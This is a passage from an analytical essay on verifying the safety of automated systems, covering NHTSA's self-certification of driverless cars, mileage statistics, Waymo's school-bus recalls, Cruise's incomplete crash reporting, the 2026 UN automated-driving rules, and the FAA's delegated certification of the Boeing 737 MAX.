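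Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Such certainty suits self-certification, since a company cannot honestly certify a matter of opinion, and it makes the rule easier to enforce. But a manufacturer can be certain only that its vehicle passes the tests, and it might be less inclined to look for failures the tests don't cover once it had the right to sell.

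One remedy is to keep some of the test conditions unpredictable. NHTSA could publish the rules for generating a scenario and vary the details, such as the speed of a crossing cyclist or the angle of the sun, each time it tests a car. The manufacturer would know the range of conditions in advance but not the exact conditions of each test. It is unclear whether such a test would be objective in the sense the court used in 1972.

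The agenda scheduled the first formal step, an advance notice that asks for comments, for October 2026. NHTSA announced a proposal on 23 October, but it dealt with lighting, including cyan lamps to show that a vehicle is driving itself (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). There was no sign of the notice on driving competence by early December. After it appears, NHTSA will still have to publish a proposed rule, take comments on that rule and issue a final version.

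The agency may also need the time for technical reasons. In its March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described continuing research on how to choose relevant test scenarios, how far to trust simulations, and how to use augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a physical test. It is also developing independent trip recorders to capture what happens around a car on the road. These could matter more than any single test, because NHTSA could compare their data with what the manufacturer reported.

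### The national strategy and the bill in Congress

On 3 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, published *America Leads* (2026), its plan for the next few years. The plan creates no binding obligations. According to Fischer, it confirms that the notice on driving competence is in preparation, promises faster exemptions and keeps NHTSA's powers over defects, recalls and crash reports. It also commits the department to seeking recognition abroad for the American self-certification model. The department supports a United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, but that regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes its own rule.

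The strategy leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged, though a federal driving standard could shift it. Under existing law, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard for that aspect only if it is identical. California's permits currently provide an advance check that NHTSA does not. If the first national standard were a minimal test of driving competence and displaced part of that check, Californians could have less verification than they do now. Courts would have to decide how much of the permit system counts as a performance standard and how much as licensing, which remains with the states.

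The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), H.R. 7390, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. It was still pending when Covington reviewed it at the end of June. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for tailored federal standards, a pilot programme that overrides state law, higher limits on deployment, and mandatory safety management systems (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards, so a mandate would let NHTSA examine how a company works as well as what it builds.

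A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed a House committee in May with provisions for automated trucks and buses, but it does not require NHTSA to create a similar framework for cars. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that critics accuse the bill of speeding untested vehicles onto the road, and that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee after the November elections, does not intend to start over. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

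### What road miles can prove

The United States has no federal driving test for driverless cars, so the main public evidence about them is their record on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much driving it would take to show that these cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. For human drivers, they used the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

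If a fleet's true death rate is exactly that, the expected number of deaths over *n* miles is 1.09 × *n* ÷ 100,000,000, and the chance of seeing none is *e* raised to minus that number. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 5 per cent:

e^(−1.09 × n ÷ 100,000,000) = 0.05

Taking logarithms, the expected number of deaths must be about 2.996, because *e* to the power −2.996 is 0.05. Then

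n = 2.996 × 100,000,000 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to show that they are no worse than human drivers, assuming nobody dies. A death would not show that the cars are worse, but the tester would have to drive them further to rule that out.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
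|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Measuring the death rate to within about 20 per cent takes longer still. The relative margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths observed, so a tester needs to observe roughly 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. No regulator could require this before sale, and it would be a strange requirement, because a company would have to run its cars on public roads until roughly 96 people had died.

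Injuries are much more common, so they yield evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, the same formula gives 3.9 million miles without an injury, which a modern robotaxi company can drive within weeks.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. At the average human death rate, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, and there would be a one in four chance of none. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Counting these deaths against Waymo would be misleading, because the national rate counts each death once,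 however many vehicles were involved. But whether the count is zero or two, 127 million miles are too few to show that the cars' death rate is below the human one.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reported about 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and about 90 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. The Congressional Research Service cites an earlier Waymo figure of an 85 per cent reduction in crashes with injuries over some 7 million miles. A difference that large over that many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

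Waymo's researchers did most of this analysis. A peer-reviewed journal published a version covering 56.7 million miles, and outsiders can check many of the crashes against the reports that NHTSA collects. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims and in an early study found 76 per cent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. Claims are useful evidence because people outside the company file them. But Waymo still supplies most of the mileage data and makes many of the choices about which human drivers are a fair comparison.

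Accumulating enough miles is becoming easier. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 275 million miles in about 20 months. If the manufacturer changes the driving software every month, however, each version covers only about 13.5 million miles, a twentieth of the distance needed. An average also reveals little about particular weaknesses. Waymo's figures were already good when its cars began failing at something every learner driver must know.

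### How failures came to light

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations in footage from its bus cameras, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until the company could be sure they would obey the law.

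In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles. No child had been hurt in these incidents, so an analysis of injuries would have missed them. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, this was a latent control gap, and the school district exposed it. The district had a camera pointing at the right place, a record that Waymo did not control, and no financial interest in the result. Its finding that violations continued after the update is especially important because it was an outside check on a fix that Waymo believed had worked.

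By July 2026 Waymo had issued another, similar recall, covering thousands of vehicles, and suspended its freeway service after some cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reports. The same month Morrison called on developers to stop their cars getting in the way of emergency crews, and NHTSA planned to meet the companies. He had no driving standard to enforce, so he could only persuade the companies or take the slower route of proving a defect. But the September strategy notes that a breach of traffic law may itself be evidence of a defect, so NHTSA can have a case over a violation like those in Austin even if no one is hurt.

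Recalls of this kind show that the system can correct itself. Waymo could change every affected car with one update, whereas a recall of faulty airbags may take years to reach every owner. But Waymo made the correction only after its cars had broken the law in traffic, with the public as part of the test.

Monitoring vehicles after sale also depends on honest reports. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The car may have been unable to avoid hitting her, but its software initiated the movement that dragged her, which is the most important fact about the crash for anyone judging that software.

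Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. When its staff met regulators the next day, they played or tried to play a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than a hundred employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. The firm blamed the failure on poor leadership, misjudgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had intended to deceive. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly for withholding safety information.

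The first federal penalty came much later, in September 2024, when Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

California could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The state could withdraw that permission once it no longer trusted the company, without first proving a defect. NHTSA had no permit to withdraw. The episode also shows that a regulator needs to receive the car's full recording automatically, even when it leaves testing to the manufacturer. If NHTSA had received it that way, as it might one day from an independent trip recorder, what Cruise's staff chose to mention would have mattered little.

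### The case for self-certification and its critics

Defenders of self-certification argue that it lets manufacturers fix faults faster. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault can send out a correction the same night, whereas if an agency had to approve each version, the faulty one might stay on the road during the review. If driverless cars do prevent most serious injuries, every month of delay also leads to avoidable deaths. Defenders also argue that manufacturers have more expertise than regulators. NHTSA was still studying how to assess automated driving in March 2026, so an approval at that time would have rested largely on the manufacturer's explanation of its own evidence. Finally, they argue that self-certification keeps liability with the manufacturer, which cannot blame an official who approved the product and pays for recalls, lawsuits and lost business when it is wrong.

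NHTSA estimates that vehicle technologies associated with its standards for ordinary cars saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, all under self-certification. This is stronger evidence for the standards than for letting manufacturers certify against them, but it does show that the two can work together. They work because the requirement is measurable and NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test. A company that lies about its brakes risks being caught by anyone who measures the stopping distance on a track. Driving competence does not yet have a measurable requirement or a test that NHTSA can repeat. The threat of lawsuits is also a weaker incentive than it looks, because lawsuits follow injuries and do little about a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

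Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for decades, is among the best-known critics. He objects that American regulators do not require companies to follow even their own industry's safety standards, one of which he helped draft. He also argues that a good average safety record is not enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still drive recklessly around a particular group, such as children near buses or people in wheelchairs, and those people would bear the risk so that others could be safer.

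Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed a different test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). After a crash, a court would ask whether a reasonable human driver would have done what the software did. If not, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, just as a careless driver would be. Victims would no longer need to hire experts to find a flaw in the code, which few could afford after a minor crash. The proposal fits the argument that verification must cover individual failures as well as the overall rate. Its weaknesses are that a court acts only after the harm and that some software failures, such as dragging someone along the road in order to park, have no close human equivalent.

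Safety groups want more checking before deployment, but many of them also accept that the cars could bring large benefits, especially to people who cannot drive. The two sides disagree less about the cars' potential than about who should bear the risk while evidence is still being gathered. A compromise would keep self-certification but require companies to give NHTSA their evidence before deployment, with independent recordings from the road afterwards. The agency would not have to approve every update, but it could find out before a crash whether a company had tested for school buses.

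### Whether the certificate protects the manufacturer in court

Meeting a federal standard does not generally protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Under the vehicle safety law, compliance does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people usually sue. The standards are minimums, and a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about 243 million dollars over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla liable for its share, even though the car carried a certification label.

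The Supreme Court made an important exception in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), when it blocked a suit over a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag. The standard then in force deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the court held 5–4 that a jury could not in effect take that choice away. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a suit over a lap belt even though the standard also offered a choice, because preserving that choice had not been an important aim of the regulators.

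The wording of NHTSA's future driving standard could therefore affect injury claims as well as which cars may be sold. At present, a person injured by a driverless car can argue that the software drove badly, and no federal driving standard blocks that claim. If NHTSA deliberately lets manufacturers choose how a car should behave in some situation, and explains that safety depends on keeping that choice open, a company could cite *Geier* and ask the court to dismiss the claim. The court might then do so without anyone judging whether the company's choice was safe.

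## The United Nations rules of 2026: one text, two kinds of verifier

Carmakers want to sell the same driverless car in the United States, where they certify it themselves, and in Europe and Japan, where a public authority must approve it first. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted safety requirements for automated driving meant to work under both arrangements. The countries concerned belong to two different treaties, so the forum adopted the requirements twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 and as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two texts set nearly the same requirements for the car and its manufacturer, but they differ in who decides whether the manufacturer has met them.

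Both rules cover software that does all of the driving under set conditions. This includes the software in driverless robotaxis and motorway systems that let drivers look away but may require them to take over again. The rules don't cover driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026).

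### Two treaties and two timetables

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under an agreement of 1958, and the GTR under another of 1998. Some countries belong to both.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | EU countries, Japan, South Korea and others | United States, China, Canada and others |
| Legal effect | Binds each country that applies it | Template for national rules |
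| Who judges the evidence | Approval authority or its technical service | Whoever national law appoints |
| Valid abroad | Yes, in other countries that apply it | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but without effect until a country adopts it |

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favour. Thirteen countries voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is then expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and to tell the forum in writing if it finds it cannot.

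Which treaty a country uses does not reliably show who verifies its vehicles. China uses the 1998 agreement, but its government approves vehicles before sale, and in January its delegate described a national rule based on the draft GTR but with more detailed provisions. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals. Both points appear in minutes reproduced in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the forum's papers.

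Regulation No. 185 should enter into force on 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections. A regulation on lane-keeping systems followed the same route in 2020 and came into force exactly six months after its notice, according to United Nations treaty records. Early reports gave different dates for the new rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, while an official at the forum told reporters January 2027.

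### The vacant place in the American version

Until shortly before the vote, the draft GTR contained language from the approval system. Paragraph 6.3.2.2.3, in the part on assessing the manufacturer's evidence, referred to the approval authority or its designated technical service. A technical service is an organisation, often a private testing company, that an approval authority appoints to carry out tests and assessments, though the authority still issues the certificate. An amendment of 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced the reference to the authority or its technical service with the word "assessment".

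The new wording keeps the task but omits who performs it, which suits a text meant for countries that have no approval authority for vehicle safety. Each country can decide this for itself, for example by appointing a government agency, hiring an outside body, or letting the manufacturer assess its own evidence.

American carmakers had worried that the draft would not allow the last of these. In February the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, told NHTSA that the assessment provisions were "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism", which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff to operate. The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR, and suggested that NHTSA could require the documents through an ordinary regulation, outside the federal safety standards, and audit them without requiring prior approval.

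NHTSA has so far chosen a weaker approach, new voluntary guidance. In July it began collecting comments for the guidance, which may include chapters on safety management and safety cases, and it will accept them until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thought it almost certain that the United States would not write the UN text into its own regulations. An American company may therefore prepare the same file for its engineers in California and for an authority in Germany, but only the German authority would have to judge it.

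In Europe, the question about the assessor is instead which country's official it should be. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that only accept approvals from elsewhere. The British delegate answered that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A pedestrian in Oslo may therefore depend on the skill of a foreign examiner whom no Norwegian official chose. The manufacturer decides where to apply, so it could look for an undemanding authority. The EU tried to reduce this weakness after Volkswagen's diesel scandal.

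### Auditing the company and its tests

Assessment begins with the manufacturer, which must run a safety management system that covers the car from design to the end of its service life, with regular internal and external audits. The authority or its technical service audits the system under Regulation No. 185, and the assessor named in national law audits it under the GTR. For example, an auditor might ask whether an engineer who finds that the software failed to detect a pedestrian can stop a release, and then ask to see a release that someone stopped.

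The Alliance complained that the draft did not specify how often audits should take place or clearly set out the qualifications auditors need. It also argued that regulating procedures does not set a minimum standard for how safely the car drives. That is true, because a well-run company can still build a car that brakes too late, and an audit is better at showing whether the company would notice the fault than at detecting it.

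The manufacturer also runs the three kinds of test. It can try thousands of versions of a dangerous situation in simulation, then repeat some of them on a track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian. On public roads, the car encounters situations that nobody thought to simulate.

A simulation that models the sensors or tyres badly can mislead, so the assessor has to judge the test tools as well as the results. The June amendment to the GTR added a duty to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. The draft also called for the qualifications of individual staff who work with the tools. The Alliance considered this excessive and warned that regulators would need deep expertise in a very specialised field. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later workshop on using simulation more widely in vehicle rules did not settle what qualifications authorities and technical services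 should have.

The manufacturer then assembles everything into a safety case and has it independently reviewed before the authority sees it. The draft did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and the Alliance wanted to allow employees from a separate part of the organisation. The Alliance also asked who would be responsible if the reviewer approved a safety case and a fault emerged later. If delegating a check does not remove the duty to make it, the manufacturer remains responsible for the car, and the reviewer is responsible for the quality of the review.

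### One claim, from the argument to the assessor

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Its main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The general requirement is that the system performs "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer breaks this down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. It must also describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and light.

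Suppose a robotaxi's domain is city streets with a 50 kilometre an hour limit, by day and night, in dry weather and rain. One of the manufacturer's claims is that the car yields to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The manufacturer argues that the car detects her as soon as she is visible, starts braking within half a second, and always passes parked vans slowly enough to stop in the distance it can see. As evidence it offers 3,000 night-time encounters in which the software never missed a pedestrian, records of its reaction times, and track tests in which the car braked at 6 metres per second squared and stopped before reaching a dummy.

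If the van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, the highest speed *v* from which the car can stop, in metres per second, is given by

0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × 6) = 15

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. Solving for speed gives about 10.7 metres per second, or 39 kilometres an hour. The manufacturer therefore limits the car to 38 kilometres an hour when it passes parked vans, and it stops in time in every track test.

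The assessor should ask how the car brakes in rain. On a wet road the same car might decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared. From 38 kilometres an hour it would then need about 19 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at roughly 21 kilometres an hour. All the evidence in the file is accurate, but the claim is false for part of the domain because the tests were run on a dry track. The manufacturer can slow the car to 32 kilometres an hour in the wet or take rain out of the domain.

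By the same reasoning as for miles without a crash, the 3,000 encounters show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than about one pedestrian in a thousand. Whether that is good enough is harder to judge, because the UN texts do not give a figure. Sidley noted that the draft GTR contained no quantitative performance requirements, only general ones such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer has to propose an acceptable rate and justify it. The assessor has to decide whether the justification is convincing, and whether the 3,000 people included enough children and wheelchair users.

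This argument also assumes that the manufacturer can test detection separately from braking. Some newer systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns with the drafting group that people can see little of how such systems reach a decision, may be unable to reproduce it, and may struggle to trace the cause of an accident. The manufacturer of such a car can still test whether it stops for the pedestrian. But if it fails once in a thousand runs, the file may not show why, and the assessor will find it harder to judge whether a proposed fix addresses the cause.

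### Confirmatory tests and reports from the road

The authority or its technical service can also test the car. Under the GTR, this confirmatory testing is "at the option of the Contracting Party", so a country can adopt the rest of the text without testing any cars itself.

A few dozen runs are too few to show that a car fails to detect fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand, but they are useful for checking the manufacturer's evidence. If the simulation predicts that the robotaxi will stop two metres short of the dummy on a wet track, and it stops only 20 centimetres short, the assessor has reason to doubt the other simulated results too. The Alliance objected that the draft did not define the scenarios precisely, and proposed auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead. That would avoid duplicated work, but every measurement in the file would then come from the company that wants to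 sell the car.

Once the car is in service, the manufacturer monitors it, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authority. The car must also record events, including images from seven seconds before each one to seven seconds after. According to Sidley, the data must be retrievable in a standard format, and the manufacturer must provide enough information to interpret it. The draft required a car to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. A car following this rule would not have tried to pull over with a woman underneath it, as the Cruise car did in San Francisco.

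Deciding which incidents to report is difficult. The Alliance pointed out that a threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need towing after a minor knock to a sensor. Too many trivial reports could make the serious ones hard to find. But a rule that required reports only after injuries or towing would not have covered the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses.

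The European Commission has proposed measures that could give earlier warning. It tested some of them on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Such measures should help to find a car that follows too closely, but would help less with one that passes a school bus illegally while leaving plenty of room.

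### Arguments instead of pass marks

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. Supporters have practical reasons for preferring this approach. For example, an authority would learn little about a lorry that drives itself only on motorways from a fixed test for a city robotaxi. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by CLEPA, the European association of car-part suppliers, praises rules that do not favour any one technology. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who run state licensing offices, also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments.

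More importantly, a safety case makes the manufacturer responsible for finding hazards that a list of tests would miss. If the manufacturer must argue that its car is safe everywhere it will operate, an assessor in Texas could ask why the argument doesn't cover school buses.

But the assessor has to notice the omission. The manufacturer chooses the domain, lists the hazards, builds the simulator and proposes the acceptable failure rate, so it determines much of what will be assessed before the assessor arrives. Even an honest file, which would include bad test results, omits hazards that nobody thought of. Finding them takes somebody who understands both the technology and the streets. The Alliance told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the draft. The Alliance has an interest in avoiding such assessments, but regulators'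 continuing uncertainty about simulation makes its warning somewhat credible.

The same vagueness worries manufacturers for the opposite reason. The draft required them to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many scenarios would be enough, and the Alliance feared "an infinite test space". It also thought the comparison with a competent and careful driver could not currently be measured. A vague standard favours a manufacturer with a weak assessor and can be hard on one with a strict assessor, which matters more when the weak assessor's approval is valid in dozens of countries.

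The EU has already tried this approach in its 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems, which also limits where they may drive and requires their behaviour to be tested in scenarios. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties. In Eriksson's account, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on sale, and the public become subjects in an experiment on the road.

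Some of this is unavoidable, since no manufacturer can drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first sale. An authority can still limit the size of the experiment by approving a few streets and a small fleet first and allowing more only as the evidence grows. Eriksson's criticism is strongest when a fleet expands faster than anyone outside the company can check it.

Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. An authority could demand a full safety case and also set a few tests with pass marks, such as one with a hidden dummy on a wet road at a speed chosen on the day. The manufacturer would still have to look for hazards that no test covers, and even a weak assessor would have some results that she could not explain away.

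The drafters know that their work is unfinished. In September British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Two authorities could therefore check the same requirement differently, or one might not check it at all. The forum is preparing guidance to make authorities' practice more uniform, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, when the regulation will probably already be in force. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that final drafts of further amendments are due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

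### A minister who must decide

The United Kingdom helped write the UN rules, but under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a minister also has to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN requirements to inform the technical approval and the Act to add national authorisation, licensing and supervision in use.

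Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Secretary of State must also publish safety principles for applying this test. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall.

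"Acceptably safe" is no more precise than "no unreasonable risk", and the minister will depend on officials who read much the same evidence from the manufacturer. The Act is clearer about who is accountable. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime. Parliament can also question the minister who signs the authorisation, which it cannot do with an examiner at a foreign approval authority.

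Much of this still depended on secondary legislation when Gardner wrote in July 2026. Once the authorisation scheme is running, a car approved in Germany under Regulation No. 185 could have a valid certificate for its driving system and still need the minister's authorisation to use that system in Britain. The minister could refuse if the German file barely covered British roundabouts.

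## The Boeing 737 MAX: manufacturer's staff acting for the regulator

An airliner, unlike an American car, needs federal safety approval before it can carry passengers. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It delegated part of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, whose own employees made many of the findings behind the type certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood kept pushing the nose down.

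### How delegation works

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) gives these powers to a unit inside a company. Boeing employs and pays the members of its unit, and it also selected them while it was developing the MAX. The FAA (2026) calls the unit "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA".

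When Boeing changes the spoilers on a wing, for example, the FAA decides which rules apply. Boeing's engineers write a certification plan for showing compliance, run the tests and write the reports. An FAA engineer then reads the evidence and decides whether the spoilers comply, unless the FAA has delegated that finding, in which case a member of Boeing's unit decides. The FAA still audits the unit and issues the type certificate.

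After the second crash, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the review. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. Those engineers had to judge the items the FAA had retained for every Boeing model and also audit the unit.

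At first, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and it handed over more as the work went on. A certification plan determines what will count as evidence, so accepting one on the FAA's behalf carries more power than checking a test result.

### Software that moved the tail

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. Under a rule for changed products, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts of the MAX that it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, so the aircraft risked breaking the FAA's rules on handling.

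Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots, which makes it a very simple artificial agent. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the nose to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could activate MCAS even when the other sensor was right.

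Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where a small movement of the stabiliser is enough. Flight tests then revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to move further. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the limit on its movement had grown from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about half of its full nose-down travel. It moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so one activation at the new limit took

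2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

At the same rate, the old limit would have taken about two seconds to reach.

The limit also applied only to a single activation. A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor was still wrong, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. If the pilot had reversed only part of the movement, the next activation began from a worse position. In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

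### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. Under the FAA's rules, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated a mistaken activation as "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous", one step worse, in rare manoeuvres. A rating of "catastrophic" would have ruled out relying on one sensor, but these two ratings did not.

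A hazardous failure may happen at most once in 10 million flight hours. JATR found that Boeing had met this figure partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant kind of manoeuvre only one thousandth of the time. The system itself could then fail far more often:

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 10,000

In other words, one failure in 10,000 hours would be acceptable. JATR objected that this discount was not standard practice in a safety assessment, because the guidance it came from was meant for choosing flight tests. The discount also did not apply to an ordinary climb, where both accidents began and where Boeing relied on the pilots.

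Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. In that time the stabiliser would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that without trouble. A pilot who needed ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. JATR found no study that supported the figure, and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. It traced three of the four seconds to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. An FAA engineer who followed the agency's own guidance might therefore have accepted Boeing's assumption. This part of the failure lay in the standard, so a different verifier might not have corrected it.

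According to the NTSB, Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause this movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they did not also have a stall warning shaking the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude, all of which a false sensor reading can set off. JATR tried one of Boeing's engineering simulators and found that the hand-operated trim wheel had none of the resistance it has in flight, which can become severe at high speed.

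In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents that covered MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. JATR believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had stayed involved.

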